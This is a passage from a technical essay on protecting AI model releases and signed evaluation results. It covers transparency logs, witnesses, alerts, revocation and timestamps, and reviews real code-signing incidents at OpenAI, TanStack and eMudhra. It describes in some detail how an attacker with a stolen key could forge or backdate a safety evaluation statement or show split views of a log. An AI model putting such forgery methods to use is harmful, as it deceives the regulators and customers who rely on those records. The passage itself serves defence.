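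The log's operator can prove that it contains an entry by arranging the hashes in a tree. Suppose the log has eight entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈. The operator hashes them in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), then hashes the pairs together, and continues until one hash is left:

*R*₈ = H(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈).

This last hash is called the root. The operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the root and the number of entries.

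To prove that the log contains entry 3, the operator supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn and compares the final value with *R*₈. The proof needs three hashes because the log has 8 = 2³ entries, and doubling the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take about 34 megabytes.

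A second kind of proof shows that the operator hasn't rewritten the log's history. When the log had four entries, its root was *R*₄ = *h*₁₋₄. A verifier who kept *R*₄ can ask for *h*₅₋₈ and check that

H(*R*₄, *h*₅₋₈) = *R*₈.

If the operator has since altered entry 2, the left half of the tree has a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a value for *h*₅₋₈ that makes the two sides equal. The proof needs more hashes for some other tree sizes, but it is still about as short as the first kind.

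### Split views and independent witnesses

A dishonest operator could show customers a version of the log that contains a false release of Assistant 5, and show the developer a version without it. Both versions would come with valid proofs, so nobody would notice unless the customers and the developer compared roots. Apple's rules for logs of website certificates forbid such conflicting views, but this helps only if someone can detect a breach. Kong warns that these logs are still vulnerable to this attack.

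Independent witnesses make it harder for a log's operator to show customers one version of the log and the developer another. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev explains that a witness adds its signature to a log's checkpoint only after confirming that the checkpoint is consistent with those it signed before. A witness that has signed the customers' version will not sign the developer's. One witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but the operator could send each version to a different witness, so verifiers need signatures from several.

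Suppose verifiers require signatures from *N* of *M* witnesses. An operator who wants to show verifiers two conflicting versions of the log needs *N* signatures on each, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses won't do this, so the operator needs at least that many dishonest ones. With 15 witnesses, that means one dishonest witness if verifiers require eight signatures, five if they require ten, and nine if they require twelve. However, if they require twelve, the log can't get enough signatures when four witnesses are offline.

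This calculation means little unless the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by separate custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, runs the network. Spreading the devices out makes it harder to steal them all or coerce every custodian. But customers who distrust TrustFabric should count the whole network as one witness, and transparency.dev calls for more independent operators.

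Sigstore enabled witnessing in its log software in November 2025, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Customers benefit only if their checking tools require the witnesses' signatures.

A verifier can also require a signature to appear in several logs, but the software has to count the logs correctly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in version 1.2.0, in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. When configured to require more than one log, the library counted entries instead of logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy the rule. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* notes that the flaw did not affect Cosign, another Sigstore tool, because Cosign requires only one log. Cosign users therefore lack the extra protection of requiring several logs.

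### Matching signatures to approvals

Witnesses don't examine the contents of a log, so the developer has to look for false entries itself. Its main check should be matching every signature to an approved release or evaluation. Each release approval names one manifest, but an evaluation approval can cover a batch by listing the model's hash, the version of the test and the maximum number of results.

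Suppose the signer made 40 signatures last week, and the company's records contain 39 approvals, each for one signature. A monitoring program pairs each signature with an earlier approval for the same hash and type of record, and finds one signature without an approval. Comparing only the totals could miss it, because if a team had also approved a release and then cancelled it before it was signed, there would be 40 of each.

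The unmatched signature is on an evaluation statement from Saturday at 03:12, which gives Assistant 5 a refusal rate of 97 per cent. The security team stops the publishing service from releasing the statement, copies the logs and investigates:

1. The team looks for a duplicate, since a job that gets no reply may send its request twice. No other signature covers the same hash.
2. It asks the evaluators whether they approved the statement but recorded the approval late. They did not, and in their last approved test the model refused only 60 per cent of the requests.
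3. It traces the request to the scoring service's account. The account is allowed to request evaluation signatures, but the job number in the request belongs to a test that ended on Friday.
4. It checks why the signer accepted a request without an approval. An administrator's account had switched off the approval rule at 03:05 and restored it at 03:20. The administrator was asleep at the time.

The evidence now suggests that someone has taken over the administrator's account, and possibly the scoring service's account. The team looks for other signatures from those 15 minutes and for earlier changes made from the administrator's account. If the HSM's log is intact and shows no other signatures from that period, the company may need to withdraw only one statement.

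An attacker with an administrator's account might also have deleted the signature from the signer's log. The developer should therefore compare several records that different people control:

| Found in | Missing from | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signer's log | Approvals | An unapproved request, a duplicate or a late record |
| HSM's log | Signer's log | Someone bypassed the signing service or edited its log |
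| Transparency log, under the developer's name | Signer's log | Someone stole a key or obtained a certificate in the developer's name |
| Approvals | Signer's log | The team cancelled the release, or the request failed |

### Alerts and the TanStack attack

A weekly comparison would often come too late, so the program should look for a match within minutes of each signature. The developer can also set alerts for events that are suspicious in themselves:

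| Alert | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The release key signs something when no release is due | Someone has taken over an account | An emergency correction |
| A new account or job requests a signature | An attacker has given themselves access | A new employee or pipeline |
| A service requests an unexpected type of claim, such as a training job asking for an evaluation statement | Someone is using the job for another purpose | A configuration mistake |
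| Someone changes the signer's rules, software or list of approvers | An attacker is preparing an unapproved signature | Planned maintenance |
| A package or model appears while the job that should publish it is failing | Code in the job has bypassed the publishing step | The job failed after publishing normally |

The first alert suits a release key that signs a few models a year, but not a training key that signs records at all hours. Alerts should go to someone who does not administer the signer. In the example, an alert about the changed rule would have come seven minutes before the false signature. If it had gone only to the administrator's account, the attacker could have deleted it.

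The last alert comes from SLSA's analysis of the TanStack attack, in which new packages appeared on npm during two release jobs that both failed. SLSA argues that monitoring for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes.

TanStack says in its own account, which traeai reproduces, that it had "no internal alerting" and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a detailed analysis on the project's GitHub page. TanStack puts the delay at about 20 minutes, though its timeline suggests 24 to 29. StepSecurity says its own scanner flagged one of the packages within minutes of publication, partly because the package contained disguised code and known signs of password theft.

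The first job failed at 19:20:47, seconds after the first set of malicious packages appeared, and a second set followed at 19:26:14. An alert that automatically suspended TanStack's publishing rights could have blocked the second set. A maintainer who received the same alert would have had less than five and a half minutes to react.

SLSA also says an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. This seems optimistic, because TanStack says much of the delay after the outside report came from waiting for npm to remove the packages.

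TanStack was also lucky that the attacker's code broke the project's tests, which made the job fail and set off the alert. It acknowledges that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Matching signatures to approvals could have caught such an attacker, but only if TanStack had approved each release individually, which it did not.

AI developers have more reason to build their own alerts, because outsiders are less likely to notice a tampered model than a tampered JavaScript package. A scanner can detect a tampered package by recognising disguised code, which altered weights don't contain.

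### Keeping unreleased models confidential

A public log can reveal a model before its launch. Sigstore explains that anyone can search Rekor by public key or artefact, and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announces a public copy of the log that is easy to query. If a developer logs a statement about "Assistant 6" three months before launch, competitors can read the name. Even without a name, a burst of evaluation signatures from one company might suggest that a launch is near.

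| Approach | What outsiders learn before launch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private log | Nothing | The developer could rewrite the log or show people different versions |
| Delayed publication | Nothing, or only that an entry exists | Outsiders can't examine the entry in the meantime |
| Public log with only hashes | Who signed, when, and how many times | Outsiders can't tell what the signer claimed, unless they guess it |

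If a statement has a standard wording and the only unknown is a whole-number percentage, someone could guess it by hashing all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matches the log. The developer can prevent this by choosing a long random value *r* for each statement *m* and logging the hash H(*r*, *m*). It keeps *r* secret until launch, then publishes *r* and *m*.

A private log with outside witnesses is probably best for unreleased models. According to Sigstore, Rekor can run separately from its other services, and witnesses need only checkpoints and hashes, not the entries themselves. At launch, the developer publishes the relevant entries with proofs that they were already in the log. Outsiders can see from the checkpoints how many entries remain secret, so an auditor can ask about them.

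A release manifest does not need to stay secret after launch, so the developer should put it in a public log. Customers can then check the log for the manifest, and the developer can watch it for false releases under its name.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already combines attestation with a public log for hundreds of millions of potential users' devices. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. As Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes it, the process works as follows:

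1. Apple puts the measurements of every software release in an append-only log.
2. Each server attests to the software it is running and supplies a public key.
3. The user's device compares the server's measurements with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.

The check is automatic, so users don't need to know about it. If Apple ran software that wasn't in the log, devices would not send it any data.

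Apple also delays publication, but promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it or when a relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. Devices may rely on software for weeks before outsiders can examine it. However, Apple can't substitute a cleaner version later, because that version's measurements would not match the log.

Researchers can use the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to list the releases, check the log's consistency and run the software on their own Macs. Apple offers $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on users' data.

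Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple were dishonest, it could certify a server that reported false information about its software. Apple tries to reduce users' need to trust it by having an outside observer monitor the inspection of new servers. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young also examined Apple's assertions about its controls over preparing the servers. These measures would make cheating harder to conceal, but users still can't check a server without relying on Apple's keys.

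In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's GPUs, the combination that the TEE.fail researchers defeated. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that it does not rely on these protections alone. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which should help it reject attestations from machines elsewhere. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors.

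InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising one vendor would not be enough to defeat the system. That depends on whether each vendor's evidence is independent of the others', which NVIDIA's was not in the TEE.fail attack. When InfoQ reported in July, Apple had not yet published its updated security guide and was still introducing the full set of protections. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that did not apply to Apple.

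PCC attests to the software that handles a request, but not to how the model behaves. A developer could extend the design by logging signed evaluation results next to each release. Customers' devices could then refuse any model without an acceptable result, using the same check that now rejects unlogged software.

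## Revoking a key or withdrawing a signed claim

A developer that finds an unapproved signature has to get verifiers to reject it, ideally without invalidating the good signatures made with the same key. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice had to revoke certificates for applications, such as ChatGPT for Mac, after malicious code came within reach of its signing keys. OpenAI mentions no keys for signing models or test results in its account of either incident.

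### The Axios incident

Axios is an open-source JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers in late March and published two malicious versions, which stayed online for only a few hours. The news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reports in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

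On 31 March, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the job had access to the signing certificate and to the material for getting Apple's approval of a new application. OpenAI mentions only the certificate, but a thief would also need the matching signing key. OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not copied the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It sensibly treated the certificate as compromised anyway.

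OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April and scheduled full revocation for 8 May. It said the root cause was a misconfigured job. The job identified a third-party component by a floating tag, which can later point to a different version, instead of by an exact hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious versions were online for only hours, so a one-day wait would probably have kept them out.

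### The TanStack incident

The attack on TanStack's packages came three days after the May revocation. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code infected two employees' devices and reached some of the source-code repositories those employees could open. The attackers copied "limited credential material" from the repositories, which also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows applications. In its answers to users' questions, OpenAI says that the incident also affected its Android signing keys. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the attackers copied any signing keys.

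OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. It disclosed the incident on 13 May and set 12 June as the date to revoke the Mac certificate, apparently the one it had introduced in April.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to phase in software that checks packages' provenance and a minimum age for packages, but the two infected devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. The minimum age probably would have, but a provenance check alone might not have, because the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance.

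A faster rollout would still have left signing keys in repositories that staff could open from their devices. If OpenAI had kept the keys in HSMs, the malicious code could have misused an employee's access but could not have copied a key.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious code ran | The job that signed Mac applications | Two employees' devices |
| What it could reach | The macOS certificate and notarisation material | Repositories with certificates for several platforms |
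| Disclosure | 10 April | 13 May |
| Date set for revoking the Mac certificate | 8 May | 12 June |
| Time from disclosure to revocation | 28 days | 30 days |

OpenAI found no evidence in either incident that anyone had signed malware in its name. It hired an outside forensics firm both times and reviewed every application that Apple had approved under the old certificates. That review is good evidence about approved applications but weaker evidence about software that a thief might have signed and never sent to Apple, because OpenAI would have no record of those signatures.

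### Notarisation gave OpenAI time

OpenAI could leave a possibly stolen certificate valid for a month because macOS also checks for a separate approval called notarisation. The developer signs an application and sends it to Apple, which scans it for malware. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a ticket, a signed record of the application's hashes and approval time, according to the Mac software maker Mothers Ruin.

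OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under each old certificate. A thief could still have signed malware with the old key, but macOS would have blocked it by default because it had no notarisation ticket. Applications that already had tickets kept working while their users updated. OpenAI said it would bring the revocation forward if it found any misuse.

The protection had gaps. Users can override the block, and Apple's scan can miss malware. MacTechNews' *Mac-Malware im Umlauf* (2026) describes a password-stealing program that had a valid notarisation until researchers discovered it. The Axios incident exposed both the certificate and the notarisation material, because the same job held them. A thief with both might have got malware approved until OpenAI blocked new notarisations. Apple's approval does not protect OpenAI's Windows certificate, and OpenAI gives no revocation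 date for it.

The first revocation confused users despite four weeks' notice. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac* reports that macOS moved old copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas to the trash and displayed a warning that it had removed malware, sometimes when nobody had opened the application. Users could not tell from the warning whether the application was real malware or had a revoked signature. They had to download the application again, and heise online's *Alleged malware* advised them to do so only from OpenAI's own website. A criminal with a fake ChatGPT installer could have exploited that confusion, so a developer should tell users in advance exactly what warning they will see.

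### A second approval for model weights

Model weights seem to have no commonly used equivalent of notarisation. If someone stole a developer's release key, most customers who check signatures would accept a newly signed malicious model until the developer revoked the key. The developer would have to choose between revoking it immediately, which could prevent working models from loading, and leaving customers exposed.

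Several organisations could provide the second approval:

| Who approves | What they could block after a suspected theft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model hub | New uploads signed with the suspect key | Customers can get the files elsewhere |
| The customer's security team | Any new model that the team hasn't approved | Each customer has to do the work |
| An independent approval service | New manifests signed with the suspect key, for all customers | Serving software has to require its signature |

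The independent service would come closest to what Apple does. It would check that a release manifest matched the developer's approvals, then sign the manifest with its own key. Serving software would load a model only if its manifest had both signatures. After a suspected theft of the developer's key, the service would reject new manifests signed with that key, but models it had already approved would keep loading. The developer's release job must not be able to request this approval on its own, or malicious code in the job could obtain both signatures.

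A transparency log can't revoke a key or withdraw a signed claim by itself. A thief with the signing key can log a malicious release like any other, and verifiers will accept the proof of logging until someone notices the entry.

### Verifiers that miss a revocation

A revocation works only where software checks for it. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) noted that a revocation affects every Mac connected to the internet. A hospital that runs Assistant 5 on a closed network has no such connection. It may have checked the signature correctly in March and have no reason to check again.

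Even connected machines can miss a revocation. In October 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could work out the keys of eight certificate authorities (CAs) run by eMudhra, an Indian company. Six were for website certificates and two for code signing. eMudhra says it revoked them within 14 hours of the report, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. According to Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected website certificates the same day. Apple began blocking them two days later.

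But some command-line tools on Macs, including curl and git, kept accepting the certificates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains that these tools use a separate file of trusted root certificates and check neither Apple's block nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate. The three newest versions of macOS got fixes on 9 November, 23 days after the report, and several older versions got them on 20 November (Oakley, 2026, *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*). On the oldest systems, the owner has to edit that certificate file by hand.

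This matters for AI developers because customers often download models with command-line tools. A developer that revokes a certificate should test the tools its customers use and publish a new version of any tool that can't receive a revocation list. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* reports that Mozilla did something similar for the eMudhra certificates, releasing new versions of Firefox to protect users whose settings stopped them from getting its block list.

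For machines without a network connection, revocation has to be planned in advance. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes devices that leave the factory with a fixed set of public keys in protected memory. If one key is compromised, the owner removes it from the set and the device uses another, but someone still has to bring the device the instruction to stop trusting the old key.

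The hospital could instead require a revocation list no more than 30 days old, signed by the developer and carried in on a disk. Without one, the software would refuse to load the model. The hospital could then load a revoked model for at most about a month, but a missed delivery could take a working model out of service. For a clinical system, a loud warning may be better than automatic refusal.

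No one can recall weights that someone has already copied and runs without any check. A quantized copy may also have no signature to revoke. The developer should therefore keep contact details for the customers it knows hold the weights, and tell them directly when it revokes a key or withdraws a claim.

### The response plan

The following order is a synthesis of these incidents and ordinary code-signing practice:

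1. Stop signing. The security team cuts off the affected accounts and jobs from the signer. It can restore access within minutes, so it shouldn't wait for proof of theft.
2. Preserve evidence. The team copies the signer's log, the HSM's log and the approval records, and takes images of the affected machines before anyone cleans or restarts them.
3. Bound the exposure. It works out the earliest time at which someone could have misused the key and when that became impossible. It lists every signature made in between, including those that appear only in a transparency log.
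4. Notify verifiers. The developer tells them which key to reject, from what date, and which statements it has suspended. It signs this notice with the root key or another key the thief could not have reached. Otherwise, the thief could announce a "replacement" key of their own.
5. Replace keys. The developer first closes the route the attacker used, then creates new keys somewhere the old route didn't lead.
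6. Recheck artefacts. It compares each affected model or statement with its approval and with the original files.
7. Re-sign what passes. The new statement gives the hash of the old one and keeps the original test date, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a new test.
8. Report. The developer publishes the cause, the dates, the statements it has withdrawn and what it still doesn't know, and corrects the report if later evidence contradicts it.

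The order can change when a second approval is in place. OpenAI had already published new versions of its Mac applications when it announced the Axios incident, so users could update right away. If a thief is already signing malicious releases, the developer should warn verifiers at once, even if it has no replacement ready.

Working out how long a key was exposed is the easiest step to get wrong. eMudhra's keys had been weak since 30 April 2025, almost 18 months before anyone reported them. The company had generated them in hardware security modules, then used its own script to move them to another manufacturer's modules. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, one line of the script cut each affected key down to a value below 256, so anyone could find it by trying every possibility.

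eMudhra at first said that another group of keys was safe because the script had handled them differently. It later found that the secret parts of those keys had been in the ordinary memory of the computer that moved them, withdrew its assurance and revoked eight more CAs. A developer should start with the longest period and the largest set of keys it can't rule out, and narrow them only when it has evidence.

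### Who decides, and how to rehearse

Any member of the security team on duty should be able to stop the signer without anyone else's approval. Revocation needs more care because it is often permanent. Microsoft's *Revoke a certificate profile in Trusted Signing* states that users of its signing service can't reverse a revocation, and that only someone with the Owner role on the account can carry one out. A sensible rule would require two people to agree, such as the head of security and a senior engineer who does not answer to the team launching the model. Each needs a deputy, and at least one person with the Owner role has to be reachable at night.

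The developer doesn't always decide when a certificate is revoked. *Code Signing Revocation Requirements Updated* (Morton, 2023) describes stricter CA/Browser Forum rules for revoking certificates after a key is compromised or used to sign suspect code, so the CA may act before the developer is ready. A platform owner can also revoke certificates by mistake, as Apple did in 2020 to Charlie Monroe, an independent Mac developer. In comments reproduced in *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* (Tsai, 2020), Monroe minded the lost day of sales less than the alerts telling his customers that his software would damage their computers. A developer should know whom to call at its CA and at each platform.

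Even certificate authorities (CAs), which revoke certificates routinely, sometimes miss deadlines. Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* records that Microsoft's CA failed to revoke a group of faulty certificates within the required five days. Few AI developers will have revoked a release key before they need to, so they should practise, perhaps twice a year and after any major change to the signer.

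To rehearse a revocation, the developer can create a test key that customers' software doesn't trust, sign some harmless files with it and then tell the team that someone has stolen it. The team has to find every signature made with the key and get a set of test verifiers to reject the files. The verifiers should include an old version of the download tool and a machine with no network. The developer measures the time until the last verifier rejects the key, since the eMudhra case shows that this can happen weeks after the CA has finished its part. The developer should sometimes run the exercise with the usual administrator absent.

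### Sorting 60 signed statements

Suppose a developer keeps its evaluation key as a file, and malicious code starts running on the machine that holds it at 14:00 on 9 June. The security team discovers this and stops the signer at 10:00 on 12 June. The team finds 60 evaluation statements signed with the key since January, and sorts them by timestamps from an independent authority:

| Statements | Evidence | Decision |
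|---|---|---|
| 48 | Independent timestamp from before 14:00 on 9 June | They stand |
| 9 | Later timestamp or none, but each matches an approval | The team suspends them, rechecks them and re-signs them with a new key |
| 3 | Later timestamp or none, and no matching approval | The team suspends them, then withdraws them |

The 48 results can remain valid because their signatures were made before anyone could have stolen the key. The team suspends the other 12 together, before it knows which are genuine. In the end, 57 of the 60 results are still usable.

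Before restoring any of the nine statements, the evaluators hash the original outputs again, run the scorer on them and compare the results with the statement. A matching approval isn't enough, because an approval for a batch of tests doesn't include the scores, and a thief could have signed a false score for an approved test.

### Why the signer's own timestamps don't count

Many signers write the date into the statement before signing it. For a statement *m* with date *d*, the signature is

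*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*, *d*)).

Anyone who has the signing key *sk* can choose the date *d* on a signed statement. On 11 June, the thief could sign a statement that Assistant 5 refused 97 per cent of the requests in a weapons test and date it 3 March, and the signature would pass verification. If the team used these dates to decide which statements remain valid, it would accept the false statement along with the 48 that do.

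The thief can't backdate an independent timestamp. The false statement would have a timestamp from 11 June or no timestamp, and the team would suspend it in either case. A witnessed entry in a transparency log can serve the same purpose, but a timestamp service on the developer's own signing machine can't, because the thief might control its clock.

The method requires rechecking some genuine results. If the evaluators signed one in March but the timestamp request failed, the team has to recheck it with the others.

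*Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* (Pinkas) allows an old signature to be accepted only if its timestamp comes before both the certificate's expiry and any revocation date. The team should therefore enter 14:00 on 9 June as the revocation date, not 12 June, when it discovered the theft. With the later date, verifiers would accept anything the thief had signed and timestamped in the previous three days.

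Microsoft's service lets the customer choose a revocation date in the past, within the certificate's lifetime. The certificate seller GlobalSign suggests a date between the legitimate signature and the malicious one. That works if the developer knows about every malicious signature. The date of the earliest possible compromise is safer, because there may be malicious signatures that nobody has found.

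Some verifiers ignore the signing date once a certificate is revoked. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Is that signing certificate still valid?* (2026), macOS accepts an application whose certificate was valid at the time of a trusted timestamp, unless the certificate has since been revoked. This is why OpenAI's older applications stopped working, even if OpenAI had signed them long before 31 March. Under the same rule, all 60 statements would fail, and the developer would have to re-sign the good ones. The developer should find out which rule its verifiers follow before it revokes anything.

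### A stolen key and the limits of short-lived certificates

Revoking a key is the right remedy only when somebody else may have used it. Other failures call for something narrower:

| Problem | Remedy | What can stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stolen a signing key | Revoke it from the earliest possible compromise, replace it and recheck later signatures | Statements with earlier independent timestamps |
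| An authorised signer has signed a false claim | Withdraw that statement and issue a correction | The key and its true statements |
| A correctly signed model is defective | Withdraw approval of that model and release a fixed version | The key and other models |
| Someone has compromised an attestation chip | Reject the chip's reports and repeat important tests elsewhere | Reports from chips without the same weakness |

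Short-lived certificates remove much of the work after a key theft. Sigstore designed its certificate authority to avoid revocation altogether.

Short-lived certificates don't help if the thief has taken over the account or job that requests them. Sigstore's *Security model* lists a compromised identity, or a compromised login service, among the things it can't protect against. Every signature the thief makes this way is valid when it is made, and revoking a certificate that expired an hour after the theft doesn't undo it.

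The developer first has to recover the account, then tell verifiers which signatures to reject. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* explains that the signatures stay in the log permanently, but verifiers can reject particular artefacts through their own policies. For example, a policy could reject everything the evaluation job signed between 9 and 12 June unless its hash is on a list of rechecked statements. The log makes that list easier to draw up because it shows what the thief signed and logged. Verifiers that don't check an updated policy will still accept the thief's signatures.

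### A false claim signed with a sound key

Suppose an evaluator enters 97 per cent instead of 60 and signs the statement with the proper key and approvals. The key hasn't been stolen, but Sigstore's *Threat Model* notes that a valid signature doesn't guarantee "that the signer should have signed the given message". Revoking the key would cast doubt on every true statement signed with it, and readers wouldn't know which statement was wrong.

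The evaluator should instead sign a withdrawal that contains the false statement's hash, the reason, the date and a link to the corrected result, and add it to the same log as the original. Verifiers have to look for withdrawals, because the old signature will still pass every cryptographic check. Anyone who relied on the false score, such as the people who approved the release, needs to reconsider any decision they based on it.

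Only the outside tester can withdraw a statement signed with the tester's own key. If the developer disagrees with the result, it can publish a signed objection, and customers can decide whom to believe. If an evaluator lied, an auditor should recheck that person's other statements too, even if the key was never compromised.

### A defective model with a valid signature

A released model may turn out to give dangerous answers or contain a backdoor. Its release signature is still accurate, because the developer did publish those files. The developer should withdraw its approval for that manifest's hash, explain the defect and publish a fixed version under a new hash. Serving software that checks for withdrawn hashes will then reject the old model.

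Apple can do this for Mac software by withdrawing one notarisation. Howard Oakley, whom Tsai also quotes, recalled that Apple had promoted notarisation as a finer control than revoking a certificate, which blocks everything signed with it. He wondered why Apple had revoked Monroe's certificate instead.

Models made from the defective one have different hashes, so withdrawing the original doesn't block them. The developer can use linking statements to find the quantized and fine-tuned versions it knows about, then test each one for the defect, since some may be unaffected. For versions made by strangers who recorded no link to the original, the developer can only publish a description of the defect and a way to test for it.

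### A compromised attestation chip

If someone has extracted a chip's attestation key, the developer's own keys may still be safe, and replacing them will not help. The remedy here is inferred from how attestation certificates work, because little has been published about revoking these chips in practice.

When a chip's key is stolen, the verifier removes the chip's identifier from its list of accepted machines and reports the theft to the manufacturer, which can revoke the certificate for everyone else. Any further response depends on the weakness. If the flaw is in replaceable software, the verifier can require a newer version and attested proof that the chip runs it. If a permanent secret has leaked, such as the root seed in AMD's Milan chips, the verifier has to reject the chip permanently. If the same method works on every chip of that type, the verifier should stop accepting the type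 wherever an attacker might have had access, even if a particular chip's key isn't known to have been stolen.

Old attestations are harder to sort than the 60 statements. Timestamps help only if the verifier can establish the earliest date the key could have been compromised, and a developer that extracts a key from its own server leaves no log entry. If the verifier doesn't trust the developer, that date may be the day the server was delivered. Unless someone was guarding or inspecting the server, every result it attested is in doubt. The regulator would have to repeat the important evaluations on hardware outside the developer's control, which is possible only if somebody has kept the exact weights, test code and settings named in the original statements.
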